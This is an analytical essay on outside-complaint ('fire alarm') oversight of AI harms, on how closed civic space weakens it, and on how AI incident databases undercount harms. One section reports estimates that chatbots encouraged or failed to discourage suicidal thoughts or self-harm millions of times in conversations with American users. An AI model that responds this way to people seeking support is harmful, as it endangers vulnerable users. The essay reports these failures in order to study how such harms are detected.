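# AI oversight that relies on outside complaints, and what happens to it where civic space is closed

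## Two ways to oversee, and what civic space means

AI oversight means finding out what artificial intelligence systems do to people and acting on the findings. Regulators, courts, legislatures and central governments all do some of it. Much of it begins only when somebody outside these bodies, such as a victim, journalist, campaign group or independent researcher, notices a harm and reports it. Political scientists call this fire alarm oversight. They contrast it with police patrol oversight, in which the overseer looks for problems itself through inspections, audits, sampling or legal demands for data. Fire alarm oversight depends on people being free to report harms. In many countries they are not, so one might expect it to fail there.

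Suppose a welfare ministry buys an algorithm to detect fraudulent claims, and the software wrongly flags irregular earnings as concealed income. The ministry stops payments to 20,000 households that did nothing wrong. In a country with a free press, one of these households writes to a newspaper. A reporter asks readers for similar cases and gets forty, a legal aid group sues, and a parliamentary committee summons the minister. If the same thing happens in a country where no newspaper will print criticism of a ministry and the lawyers who used to bring such suits have lost their licences, each household knows only about its own case and may well assume that it made a mistake in its paperwork. The ministry sees spending fall and fraud detections rise, as it intended, so the fault could continue for years even if no one there hides it.

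### Patrols and alarms

The vocabulary comes from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), an article about how the United States Congress controls the agencies to which it delegates power. Like any employer, Congress cannot watch its agents perfectly, because watching is expensive or impossible. An agency therefore knows things that Congress does not, and it may slack or steer policy towards its own preferences. A parliament has the same problem with a welfare ministry, and the ministry has it with its software supplier.

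Magazinnik (2020), in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lays out the assumptions behind McCubbins and Schwartz's argument. Congress can oversee executive agencies in two ways. In a police patrol, it reads documents, commissions scientific studies, sends observers into the field and holds hearings, all on its own initiative and at its own expense. In a fire alarm system, it writes rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor agencies by giving them access to information, standing to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and help in acting together. McCubbins and Schwartz also assume that executive agencies act as agents of Congress, and that members of Congress want re-election and therefore want credit for what goes well and little blame for what does not.

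If so, legislators will prefer alarms, because interest groups then do the monitoring at their own expense. Legislators also avoid spending effort, as they would on patrols, on agency conduct that no constituent minds, and they can claim credit for fixing what people complain about. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of anonymous graduate-school notes on the article, gives another reason. Legislatures often state their goals so vaguely that an inspector could see a violation and not recognise it until an injured party objects. A statute that promises welfare claimants a fair assessment would be an example.

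The article also suggested that Congress might be in control even when it held few investigations. Earlier critics had taken the lack of investigations as a sign that Congress neglected its duty. A legislature with good alarms does not need to look for problems, and an agency that expects a complaint may behave better in advance, as Cameron and Gordon note in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021).

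This holds only while the alarm works. Suppose an overseer puts the chance that the welfare algorithm is faulty at 20 per cent, and then hears nothing for a year. If a fault would have produced a complaint nine times in ten, the chance of a fault falls to about 2 per cent by Bayes's rule, and the overseer can sensibly turn to other business. If a fault would have produced a complaint only one time in twenty, the chance falls only to about 19 per cent, though the overseer has heard the same silence. (The numbers are invented and leave out false alarms.) A ministry that expects no complaints also has less reason to take care, so the starting figure ought to be higher in a country where faults rarely produce complaints.

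### When an overseer can believe an alarm

A complaint that does arrive may be false. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) examines when a legislature can learn from one. A legislature can get information by monitoring the agency directly, by taking the agency's report on itself, or by listening to a knowledgeable third party. Monitoring takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating. The agency has the facts but may not want to share them. Listening to a third party takes the legislature little effort, but gives that party an opportunity to mislead it. Lupia and McCubbins count the agency's self-report as a fire alarm too. For AI, it is better to reserve the term for outsiders' reports, because a developer legally required to report its own incidents has quite different motives from a victim or a journalist.

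Their model is a game between a legislature and a single fire alarm. Policies are points on a line from 0 to 1. The agency has proposed a policy *o* to replace the status quo *sq*, and the legislature wants whichever is closer to its ideal policy *P*. The legislature does not know where *o* lies, but the alarm does. The alarm has its own ideal point *F* and tells the legislature that *o* is either better or worse than *sq*. Then, with probability *v*, a verifier reveals the true position of *o*, and the alarm incurs a penalty *t* if it lied. Before accepting or rejecting *o*, the legislature may also spend resources to find out for itself where *o* lies, which is a patrol.

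The expected penalty for a lie is *t* × *v*. Each player's loss is its distance from the policy that results, so the most the alarm can gain by switching the outcome is the distance between *o* and *sq*. If that distance is smaller than *t* × *v*, the alarm has no incentive to lie, whatever policy it prefers. With a penalty of 0.4 and a one in four chance of verification, the threshold is 0.1, so a legislature that hears "worse" can rule out every proposal within 0.1 of the status quo on the better side. It cannot rule out a lie about a large change, so a person who alleges a disaster may need other grounds for being believed.

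An overseer has reason to believe a complaint if it knows that the complainant wants what it wants. If it knows that their interests conflict, it learns nothing from the message. A complaint is also more credible if it took money or effort, because people rarely spend either on what they do not care about. In the formal model, the agency must spend something to propose *o*, which reveals that *o* differs appreciably from *sq*. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment published alongside the model, applies this condition to the people who complain, noting that a source may be credible because it took a costly action. The prospect of verification also makes complaints more truthful, even if nobody ends up checking them, because a false one could be exposed. A legislature can encourage verification by setting rival groups against each other, since each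 has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

Except in extreme cases, none of these conditions is necessary or sufficient. But when the penalty, the shared interest, the cost and the verifier are all missing, the legislature cannot learn from alarms. If patrols are also too expensive, delegation is, in Lupia and McCubbins's terms, equivalent to abdication.

Closed civic space pushes these conditions in opposite directions. Complaining at the risk of prison is a very costly action, so the model implies that an overseer should give such a complaint more weight than one that cost only a postage stamp. Repression might therefore leave fewer alarms but more credible ones. But repression also removes the rival groups and newspapers that could check a complaint, and it undermines the penalty for lying. That penalty separates true reports from false ones only if true reports escape it. Where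 an official can punish any embarrassing statement as a false one, the penalty deters true reports along with false ones.

### Objections to relying on alarms

Alarms favour people who are already organised. Bawn describes an organised interest as having the expertise to understand what an agency is doing and a reputation to protect, so it is both better able to complain and easier to believe. Unorganised people, such as welfare claimants, must first put effort into learning what has happened to them. The legislature also chooses whose access to ease, and it can favour its friends. The law of standing, which decides who may sue, can keep people out. Lupia and McCubbins cite Allen v. Wright (1984), in which parents of Black schoolchildren could not challenge tax exemptions for racially discriminatory private schools because they could not show that anyone had personally denied their children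 equal treatment. Lupia and McCubbins answer that a legislature can correct the bias by widening access. American environmental statutes give wide standing, and some federal agencies have set up consumers' counsel offices that help to pay for challenges to agency proposals. This is a fair answer, but it assumes a legislature that wants to hear from the unorganised.

Complaints are also one-sided. Cameron and Gordon report an analysis by the economist Canice Prendergast of agencies that hand out benefits. Students protest to a professor about grades that are too low, never about grades that are too high, and an agency's clients behave the same way. Households that the welfare algorithm wrongly refuses will complain if they can, but those it wrongly pays will not, so even a perfect alarm shows the overseer only one kind of error. Complainants may also raise false alarms. Cameron and Gordon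 describe work on American courts in which a dissenting judge with extreme views signals so often that the Supreme Court stops listening. Bawn expects something similar of pressure groups, because their views are nearly always more extreme than those of a legislature that has to balance many constituencies.

Part of the reply is that overseers can discount for known bias. In Bawn's example, most legislators know what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association want on air quality. In elections, a challenger raises the alarm and voters are the overseers. Cameron and Gordon set a stricter condition for this case. The evidence must be checkable with almost no effort or expense, or the accused will call it fake and voters will often disregard it. They conclude that trusted media and investigative journalism are extremely important. If they are right, a free press matters to alarm oversight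 even when someone else raises the alarm.

Another criticism is that the theory gets Congress partly wrong. It implies that patrols should be rare because alarms take so much less effort, but MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point to research showing that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023), using new quantitative and qualitative data, suggests that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, adds that this oversight significantly affects agencies even though Congress is poorly designed for it. Some of it is no doubt a response to alarms, since MacDonald and McGrath describe committees that answer alarms to look good to the groups that raised them. Lupia and McCubbins's model also lets an overseer use both methods,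 or neither. The findings weaken the prediction that legislators will mostly wait for alarms, but not the account of how an alarm informs them. They are also somewhat encouraging for countries where civic space is closed, because an overseer without alarms can still patrol.

Probably the most damaging objection concerns what happens after a complaint is raised. The political scientist Terry Moe held that Congress has little influence over agencies. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, another set of anonymous notes, the objection is that theorists of control show how it could work but not that it does, and that legislators have more important concerns and act only on agencies that draw political attention. Ban and Hill (2024) judge the dispute between strong and weak control unresolved after decades of research. They add that even a legislature that learns of misconduct may struggle to correct it,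 because civil service protections and the separation of powers limit what it can order. Magazinnik's course contrasts McCubbins and Schwartz with Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies move first and can use procedure to their own advantage. Her example is free contraception under the American health care reform of 2010. The law ran to more than 2,400 pages but did not settle the question, and a government department decided it by rule.

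### What the theory takes for granted

These disputes are about how well alarms work in a democracy. They assume some conditions that someone writing about the United States in 1984 could leave unstated.

Outsiders must be able to see the harm. A claimant sees their own refusal, but not the software behind it or the other refusals. To trace 20,000 individual cases to one faulty algorithm, somebody must collect and compare cases and obtain some documents, which takes skill and money. EU SEE's *Overview of Alerts October 2026* (2026) summarises a joint survey with CIVICUS on the effects of funding cuts, in which one in three civil society organisations said they were fighting for survival. Complaints can therefore stop for lack of money even in a country where the law permits them.

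They also have to be able to speak safely. Fear that the ministry will look again at its file may be enough to silence a household on benefits, even without the threat of prison. Two thirds of the organisations in the same survey said their work had become less safe.

Hall and Miler (2021) ask what legislators do after someone raises an alarm, "if anything, and why". They start with the individual legislator, who decides whether to write a letter, give a speech, introduce a bill or, more commonly, confront the agency in an oversight hearing. Where there is no such legislator, or nobody can reach one, the complaint goes unanswered.

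The overseer also has to want to know about harm. McCubbins and Schwartz attribute this motive to the wish for re-election. A government that faces no real election lacks that motive, though it may have others, and some authoritarian governments do run complaint channels. The hard case is when the overseer ordered the harm. If the government told the ministry to cut the welfare rolls by any means, it won't want to act on a complaint about wrongful refusals.

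Large numbers of victims can make up for weak links, up to a point. If each of the 20,000 households has one chance in a thousand of making a complaint that reaches the overseer, the overseer should expect about twenty complaints and is practically certain to receive at least one. If each household's chance is a hundred times smaller, the probability that even one complaint arrives drops to about 18 per cent. These figures are again invented, and they overstate the chance of a complaint getting through in a closed country. They treat the households as independent, but a single order to editors silences all of them at once. When a harm falls on only a few dozen people, there are too few victims to make up for weak links, even in an open country.

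### Civic space and how the CIVICUS Monitor rates it

Civic space is the practical freedom to associate, assemble and speak, which includes the freedom to publish and to investigate. It most directly affects whether people can speak safely, but also who can see a harm and who will listen. The CIVICUS Monitor, a research partnership of civil society organisations that began in 2017, is the best-known attempt to measure civic space worldwide. Its *Methodology* (2025) defines civic space as respect "in policy, law and practice" for the freedoms of association, expression and peaceful assembly, and the extent to which states protect them.

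The Monitor scores each of 198 countries and territories from 1 (entirely restricted) to 100 (unrestricted) and sorts the scores into five bands: open, narrowed, obstructed, repressed and closed. The score combines existing indicators from Freedom House on association, V-Dem on peaceful assembly and Reporters Without Borders on expression. It also draws on narrative reports by civil society organisations, which the Monitor's staff code by fixed guidelines, and on assessments by CIVICUS and its research partners. If closed civic space makes alarm oversight fail, it should fail in countries in the repressed and closed bands.

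The newest edition, CIVICUS Monitor's *Global Findings 2026* (2026), published on 8 December 2026, places 87 countries and territories in those two bands, over 20 more than in 2018. Twelve countries dropped to a lower band during the year, and a record six of them lost the open rating. Only 7 per cent of the world's people live in countries with free or relatively open civic space, the same rounded figure as the year before. CIVICUS Monitor's *In Numbers* (2025) shows that 39 countries were open and 83 were repressed or closed in that earlier edition. The 83 had 73 per cent of the world's population, and the closed countries alone had almost 31 per cent. China, Hong Kong, Vietnam and Myanmar were among the closed in 2025, while Japan and Taiwan were the only open ones in Asia, according to Malay Mail (2025). The United States was rated obstructed, the middle band.

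Recent downgrades show what can lower a country's rating. CIVICUS Monitor's *Sweden downgraded in new global ratings report on civic freedoms* (2026) attributes Sweden's fall from open to narrowed mainly to the prosecution of peaceful climate protesters, some of them for sabotage, a wartime offence that carries up to four years in prison. Portugal lost its open rating largely because of police violence at housing protests, according to Euronews's *Portugal pasa de tener un espacio cívico "abierto" a "restringido"* (2026).

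The headline percentage depends heavily on where the Monitor draws the lines between bands. In the 2025 edition, the share of people living in open or narrowed countries roughly halved, falling by 7.5 percentage points to 7.2 per cent. Nearly the whole fall came from the Monitor moving five countries down to obstructed: the United States, Germany, France, Italy and Argentina. Together they hold about 600 million people, or some 7 per cent of humanity. The decline in each country may be real, but a German reporter's ability to investigate a welfare algorithm did not halve that year, and the Monitor itself describes its ratings as broad bands that cover a variety of conditions. Similarly, the Swedish trials of climate protesters are weak evidence of whether a newspaper can investigate a benefits agency. For AI harms, the distance between the top and bottom of the scale is informative, but small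 moves near the top are much less so.

The Monitor's count of violations itself works as a fire alarm, because civil society partners supply much of the information. Regular updates cover only about 160 of the 198 countries. Where repression has left few groups to report abuses, the count may be low because abuses go unreported.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that alarm oversight of AI fails where civic space is closed could mean at least three different things, and evidence against one may support another.

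On the broadest reading, alarms fail in closed countries for all AI harms. The same fear and censorship silence every kind of complainant, so on this reading a private lender's faulty credit score and a delivery company's dangerous scheduling software go uncorrected, as the welfare algorithm does. This reading would be false if there were even one well-documented class of AI harm that people in a closed country regularly report and officials then regularly correct.

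On a narrower reading, alarms depend mainly on whether the overseer wants to know about a harm. They then fail only for harms that the state causes or would be embarrassed to admit. A government may welcome, or even invite, complaints that a lender is cheating its customers, but it will not want to hear that its own ministry has wrongly cut off 20,000 households. The two kinds of harm could be hard to separate in practice, since a private firm may have official owners or protectors, and the central government may welcome news of a local government's fault.

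The remaining possibility is that alarms are too weak everywhere for closure to be the main problem. Victims of an algorithm often cannot tell that one was involved, in Stockholm as much as in Hanoi, and public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on newspaper reports. Closure reduces detection by the difference between the share of harms detected in an open country and the share detected in a closed one. If an open country detects 60 per cent and a closed one 5 per cent, closure severely weakens oversight. If the open country detects only 8 per cent and the closed one still detects 5, the loss is three percentage points, and more patrols would be the better remedy in both places.

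## From a harm to a public record: the stages at which AI incidents are lost

No one knows what share of AI harms are detected, in open countries or closed ones, because there is no complete list of them. The closest substitutes are incident databases, which are public collections of AI incidents drawn mostly from news reports. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, compiled by volunteers and editors, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A harm has to pass several stages before it appears in either database. Some harms are lost at every stage, and censorship can explain only part of that loss.

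### The six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident's route into a database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

Detection requires a harm that somebody can notice. The households in the welfare example notice that their payments have stopped, but a borrower whose interest rate a credit model sets two percentage points too high cannot tell, because the lower rate never appears on any document. Companies monitor their systems automatically, but this does not replace reports from people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. It adds that companies may be unable to detect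 harms with diffuse effects unless the people affected report them.

Attribution means recognising that an AI system's failure caused the harm. A claimant whose refusal letter is signed by a civil servant may blame that person. Experts also have trouble with attribution. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

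At the recording stage, somebody has to document the harm, and the record has to survive. If the ministry's software overwrites its risk scores every month, a household that asks in June why it lost its money in March may get no answer. Even incidents that become public can be poorly documented. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. In 112 of them, the reports did not contain enough information to classify the harm to the individual child.

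Disclosure happens when the record reaches someone who reports it, such as a journalist or a campaign group. Companies seldom disclose incidents voluntarily. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents appeared in those filings. Some companies may have admitted failures elsewhere, and a few jurisdictions now require developers to tell an authority. Still, outsiders probably do most of the disclosing, which makes this the stage most exposed to repression.

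Capture depends on the database. A story in a provincial Vietnamese newspaper may be entirely public and still escape an editor who reads English.

Finally, the report has to fit the database's scope, which varies between databases. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event". The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm resulted, and classes events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards. The AIAAIC Repository, which collects AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A fault that wrongly stops benefits for a few households at a time, over years, would probably not count as sudden.

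Some harms are much more likely than others to pass the filters. Mengesha and colleagues give a high chance of inclusion to an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral, and to a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. They give a moderate chance to cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court, and to terrorism-related incidents that states suppress on national security grounds. Their example of a low chance is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single borrower can afford to pursue it and no journalist reports it. Eventually the lender replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern, even where there is no censorship.

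### What an empty record means

If each filter lets through a certain share of the harms that reach it, the chance that a harm ends up as a public record is the product of the shares:

P(record) = detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × scope

Each share is a proportion of the harms that passed all the earlier filters, so multiplying the shares gives an exact result even if the filters affect one another. Mengesha and colleagues write that reporting biases multiply across the stages. The formula and values below only illustrate that idea, since nobody has measured the six shares for any country. The table shows what happens to 1,000 harms in an open country, where every filter lets through 80 per cent, and in a closed one, where disclosure falls to 10 per cent and capture to 30 per cent.

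| Filter | Share passing, open | Harms left, open | Share passing, closed | Harms left, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.8 | 800 | 0.8 | 800 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 640 | 0.8 | 640 |
| Recording | 0.8 | 512 | 0.8 | 512 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 410 | 0.1 | 51 |
| Capture | 0.8 | 328 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Scope | 0.8 | 262 | 0.8 | 12 |

In the open country, nearly three quarters of harms go unrecorded, although no single filter is severe. In the closed country, about 12 in 1,000 are recorded. If the database hired translators and raised capture there from 0.3 to 0.8, that number would rise only to about 33. With free disclosure and capture still at 0.3, it would rise to about 98.

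The last two filters determine what foreign researchers can read in an incident database, but they may have little effect on what a ministry or court inside the country finds out. The number of harms left after disclosure, 410 in the open country and 51 in the closed one, is closer to what a domestic overseer could learn. A citizen's private complaint to an official might never enter a database, so an empty database does not prove that the government is unaware of harms.

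Suppose that 50 harms occur in each country in a year, and that each harm within a country has the same chance of leaving a record, independently of the others. The chance that the open country has no records is (1 − 0.262)^50, or about one in four million. In the closed country it is (1 − 0.0123)^50, or about 0.54. An analyst who finds no incidents listed for the open country can safely conclude that it did not have 50, but an empty list for the closed country is slightly more likely than not even if all 50 happened. The chance of an empty list falls below 5 per cent with ten harms in the open country and about 240 in the closed one.

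Suppose inspectors also patrol each country and find 20 per cent of harms, whether or not anyone has complained about them. The chance that a given harm is found by complaint or patrol is then 1 − (1 − 0.262) × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, in the open country and 1 − (1 − 0.0123) × 0.8, or about 21 per cent, in the closed one. Adding the patrol raises the share of harms found by about half in the open country and multiplies it by 17 in the closed one. If 50 harms occurred in the closed country, the patrol would reduce the chance of missing them all from 0.54 to less than one in 100,000.

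These results assume that inspectors find harms independently of what has already become public, which is often a poor assumption. Inspectors may look into harms that newspapers have already reported. The open country's combined figure could range from 26 per cent, if its inspectors found only harms that were already public, to 46 per cent, if they found only harms that everyone else had missed. The closed country's total can vary only between 20 and 21 per cent, because complaints contribute so little to it. The bigger concern there is that the 20 per cent may be too high, since the inspectors work for the government that closed the newspapers.

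Harms may not be independent of one another either, since a single court order can keep many cases secret at once. If there is a one in ten chance that a court in the open country grants a secrecy order covering all 50 cases, the chance of an empty list is at least one in ten, whatever happens at the other filters.

### News reports and compulsory reports in California

California offers a rare chance to check news-based incident records against a list that does not depend on the news. State law requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage once a year, and penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database for each month from January 2019 to February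 2025. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month.

Abraham and colleagues used two statistics. One, the Pearson correlation, measures how closely two series rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means that they have no linear relation. The correlation between the monthly news-based counts and collisions was 0.123. Its square is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line prediction from the other would account for, so the news-based counts explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in collisions. Late reporting does not seem to be the reason for the weak correlation. When they shifted the series against each other by up to six months, the correlation reached at most 0.199, at a lag of two months, and none of the shifts gave a statistically significant result.

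Cohen's kappa measures how often two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. Abraham and colleagues assigned each month to one of six phases, which run from no evidence of incidents through rapid expansion to rare and mitigated. They did this once from the news-based counts and once from the state's. The labels agreed in 15.3 per cent of months. Given how often each label occurred, chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7 per cent. Kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

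κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Neither statistic gives the share of collisions that reached the database, and the two series do not cover exactly the same events. The news-based series seems to include Teslas, which a human driver supervises, and a few incidents outside California, while the state's includes minor bumps that few newspapers would print. Some disagreement in the labels was also inevitable, because the news-based counts put 54 per cent of months in the phase with no evidence of incidents and the state's counts put none there. Kappa therefore could not have exceeded about 0.4 even if all the other months had matched. The paper also describes the period as 85 months, although its dates span 74, so the exact values are somewhat doubtful, but they are so low that a correction would probably not change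 the conclusion.

The database had no self-driving incident in more than half of the months, yet companies reported at least one collision to the state every month. An overseer who relied on the news would therefore have heard of no collisions for several months a year. The CIVICUS Monitor rates the United States only as obstructed, but no one stops Californian reporters from writing about self-driving cars, a subject they follow closely. The collisions were missing because most of them were not newsworthy. Even with a free press, the number of news reports is a poor guide to how often small harms occur, and a share of 0.8 at every filter is much too high for harms of this kind. This supports the view that alarms are weak everywhere.

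Large harms get more attention. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended all its autonomous operations and several states opened investigations. Abraham and colleagues also read the news-based entries with some knowledge of the industry and could pick out important changes, such as Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its departure after an incident in October 2023. They did the reading themselves and in hindsight, so it is uncertain how well other experts would do at the time. Still, in an open country, alarms probably catch fatal crashes fairly well and minor collisions badly.

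The gap can be far wider where companies have no duty to report. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm about 2.4 million times in 2024 and 4 million times in 2025 in conversations with Americans who had sought support. They started with OpenAI's published figures on how often its models responded badly and on the share of its weekly users whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15 per cent. They then extended these figures to other chatbots and multiplied by estimates of American users. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and the rest were safety tests and general accounts of the problem.

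Most of the 4 million conversations presumably led to no injury, so nobody would expect an article about each. The estimate also relies heavily on one company's figures about itself. But even if it is ten times too high, the records cover only a tiny fraction of the failures. The records are also misleading about the trend. Entries rose sixfold in a year, while estimated failures rose 1.7-fold and relevant conversations tripled. By this estimate, chatbots failed less often per conversation in 2025, though counting database entries would have suggested that they were rapidly getting worse.

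### Who and what fills the databases

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles. Mengesha and colleagues count 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. Of the submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it. Some set up keyword alerts, and some use translation software to cover sources in other languages. Human editors then decide whether the case belongs in the database and which reports describe the same event.

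Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The Guardian supplied the most reports, with 143, followed by the Verge, the New York Times and the Washington Post. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that the top submitters are or were editors of the database, and that most other people submit a single report. Coverage of a whole country may therefore depend on whether one of a few people reads its newspapers. Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias strongly affects the database's statistics, and they use the database mainly to study how companies and governments respond to incidents.

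The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers to find AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The page gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and 30. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, several times the total in the AI Incident Database.

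Some of that difference comes from repetition. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so coverage of a court case or investigation months later is likely to appear as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American self-harm cases in 2025 and found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. The monitor can therefore count one harm several times, and it also misses many others.

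Automation helps a monitor find more of the incidents that are already public, but it does not lead to more being disclosed. The OECD's monitor draws on what the OECD calls "reputable international news outlets", so it misses any harm that no such outlet has covered. The OECD acknowledges that the incidents it records are probably only a subset of those that occur, and it plans to add public submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. In a country where civic space is closed, court rulings and official decisions would help only if the state published them.

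AI incident databases cover countries very unevenly. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, calculates that African countries accounted for about 1.3 per cent of incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2 per cent in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. Agarwal and Nene found that three countries accounted for almost 60 per cent of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository in May 2024: the United States (46.9 per cent), the United Kingdom (6.5 per cent) and China (5.9 per cent).

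The two African figures differ by a factor of three, although the continent and its newspapers are the same. Iradukunda reports that the AI Incident Database searches regional sources, including African news outlets and fact-checking services, which may partly explain the difference. If so, some of the missing African incidents were already public but were lost at the capture stage, and more press freedom would not recover them.

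### Why a country may have few records

Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both point out that a count of incidents mixes together how much people use AI, how often it harms them per use, and how likely a harm is to become a record. In symbols:

records = exposure × harm rate × P(record)

A country may have few incidents in a database because it uses little AI or because few of its incidents are reported. The count alone is not enough to tell which, so repression is only one of several possible causes of thin coverage.

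The simplest explanation for a country's short list of recorded incidents is that people there use less AI. Fewer harms then occur, and the list may be accurate. Poorer countries tend to have fewer AI systems, but poverty also makes a harm less likely to be recorded, because newspapers have fewer reporters and victims have less money for lawyers. Iradukunda describes the monitoring of AI harms in Africa as severely underdeveloped even as governments and companies there adopt more AI. If this is right, low use explains less of the shortage of records as adoption grows.

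Language mainly affects capture. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English, so an incident in Germany or Japan may be missing for reasons unrelated to that country's government.

Editors also differ in what they find interesting. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common subject overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets gave them a substantially smaller share of their coverage than outlets in the other four countries. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI and left-leaning ones about social and economic risks. The sample includes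 only English-language articles, and paywalls and dead links reduced it from 178,172 to 31,252. Still, American outlets of both leanings publish under the same laws, so censorship can hardly explain the difference between them.

Media interest also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and some decline. A fall in reports on one theme may mean only that editors have moved on.

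Repression lowers the chance that a harm is recorded, mostly at disclosure, but existing counts do not separate its effect from those of other factors. China has about twenty times the population of the United Kingdom but fewer incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, 53 against 59, as one would expect if censorship hid most Chinese harms. But India, which has even more people and a much less tightly controlled press, had only 21. China's count may be higher than India's because China uses AI more heavily or because foreign newspapers are interested in Chinese technology. Either could hide a large effect of censorship in the totals.

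Most of the African incidents in the databases are deepfakes, scams and other harms involving information. Iradukunda attributes this to such harms being easier to discover than harms inside institutions. Repression would produce a similar pattern, since it should be more likely to hide a ministry's faulty algorithm than a fraudster's fake video. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing harms that are equally hard to discover but differ in whether they embarrass the state, such as a private lender's biased credit model and a welfare ministry's biased fraud model.

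### How to isolate the effect of repression

A search found no studies relating counts of AI incidents to press freedom. Much of the data for such a study already exists, but even a strong correlation would prove little on its own, because many of the freest countries are also rich, use a lot of AI and have newspapers that database editors read.

One improvement is to study a single product that people use everywhere, such as a popular chatbot, and compare records per million users. This accounts for differences in exposure but would hold the harm rate only roughly constant because, as Iradukunda notes, models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data.

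A better test would follow the same countries over time. Suppose a government closes its independent newspapers within a year, while its people go on using the same AI systems, speaking the same language and earning about the same. A researcher would compare records from before and after the closure with those from a similar country that stayed open, counting harms by the state and harms by private firms separately. If records of private harms fell from 20 a year to 15 and records of state harms from 20 to 3, while both stayed level in the open country, private records would be at 75 per cent of their former number and state records at 15 per cent. Most other changes, such as a database losing the one contributor who knew the language, should affect both types about equally. The additional fivefold fall in state records would therefore be a fair estimate of the closure's specific effect on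 reports that embarrass the state.

This design would also help to choose between readings of the main claim. If alarms fail for all harms in closed countries, both types of record should fall sharply. If they fail only where the overseer does not want to know, records of private harms should fall much less. However, a ministry that no longer fears the press may become more careless, so actual harms could rise while records fall, and the test would then understate the effect. The OECD also changed its database method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models, and has been reclassifying earlier entries since. Researchers comparing records across that date could mistake a change in software for a change in press freedom.

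Such a test would show how much the chance of a record fell, but not how many harms remain unseen. For that, epidemiologists and ecologists use capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists. An ecologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them and counts how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake must hold many fish. With n₁ cases on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the estimated total is:

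N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a database lists 60 AI incidents in a country, a legal aid group has 40 in its files, and 12 appear in both. The database includes 12 of the group's 40 incidents, or 30 per cent. If it also includes 30 per cent of all incidents in the country, its 60 imply a total of 200. The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither.

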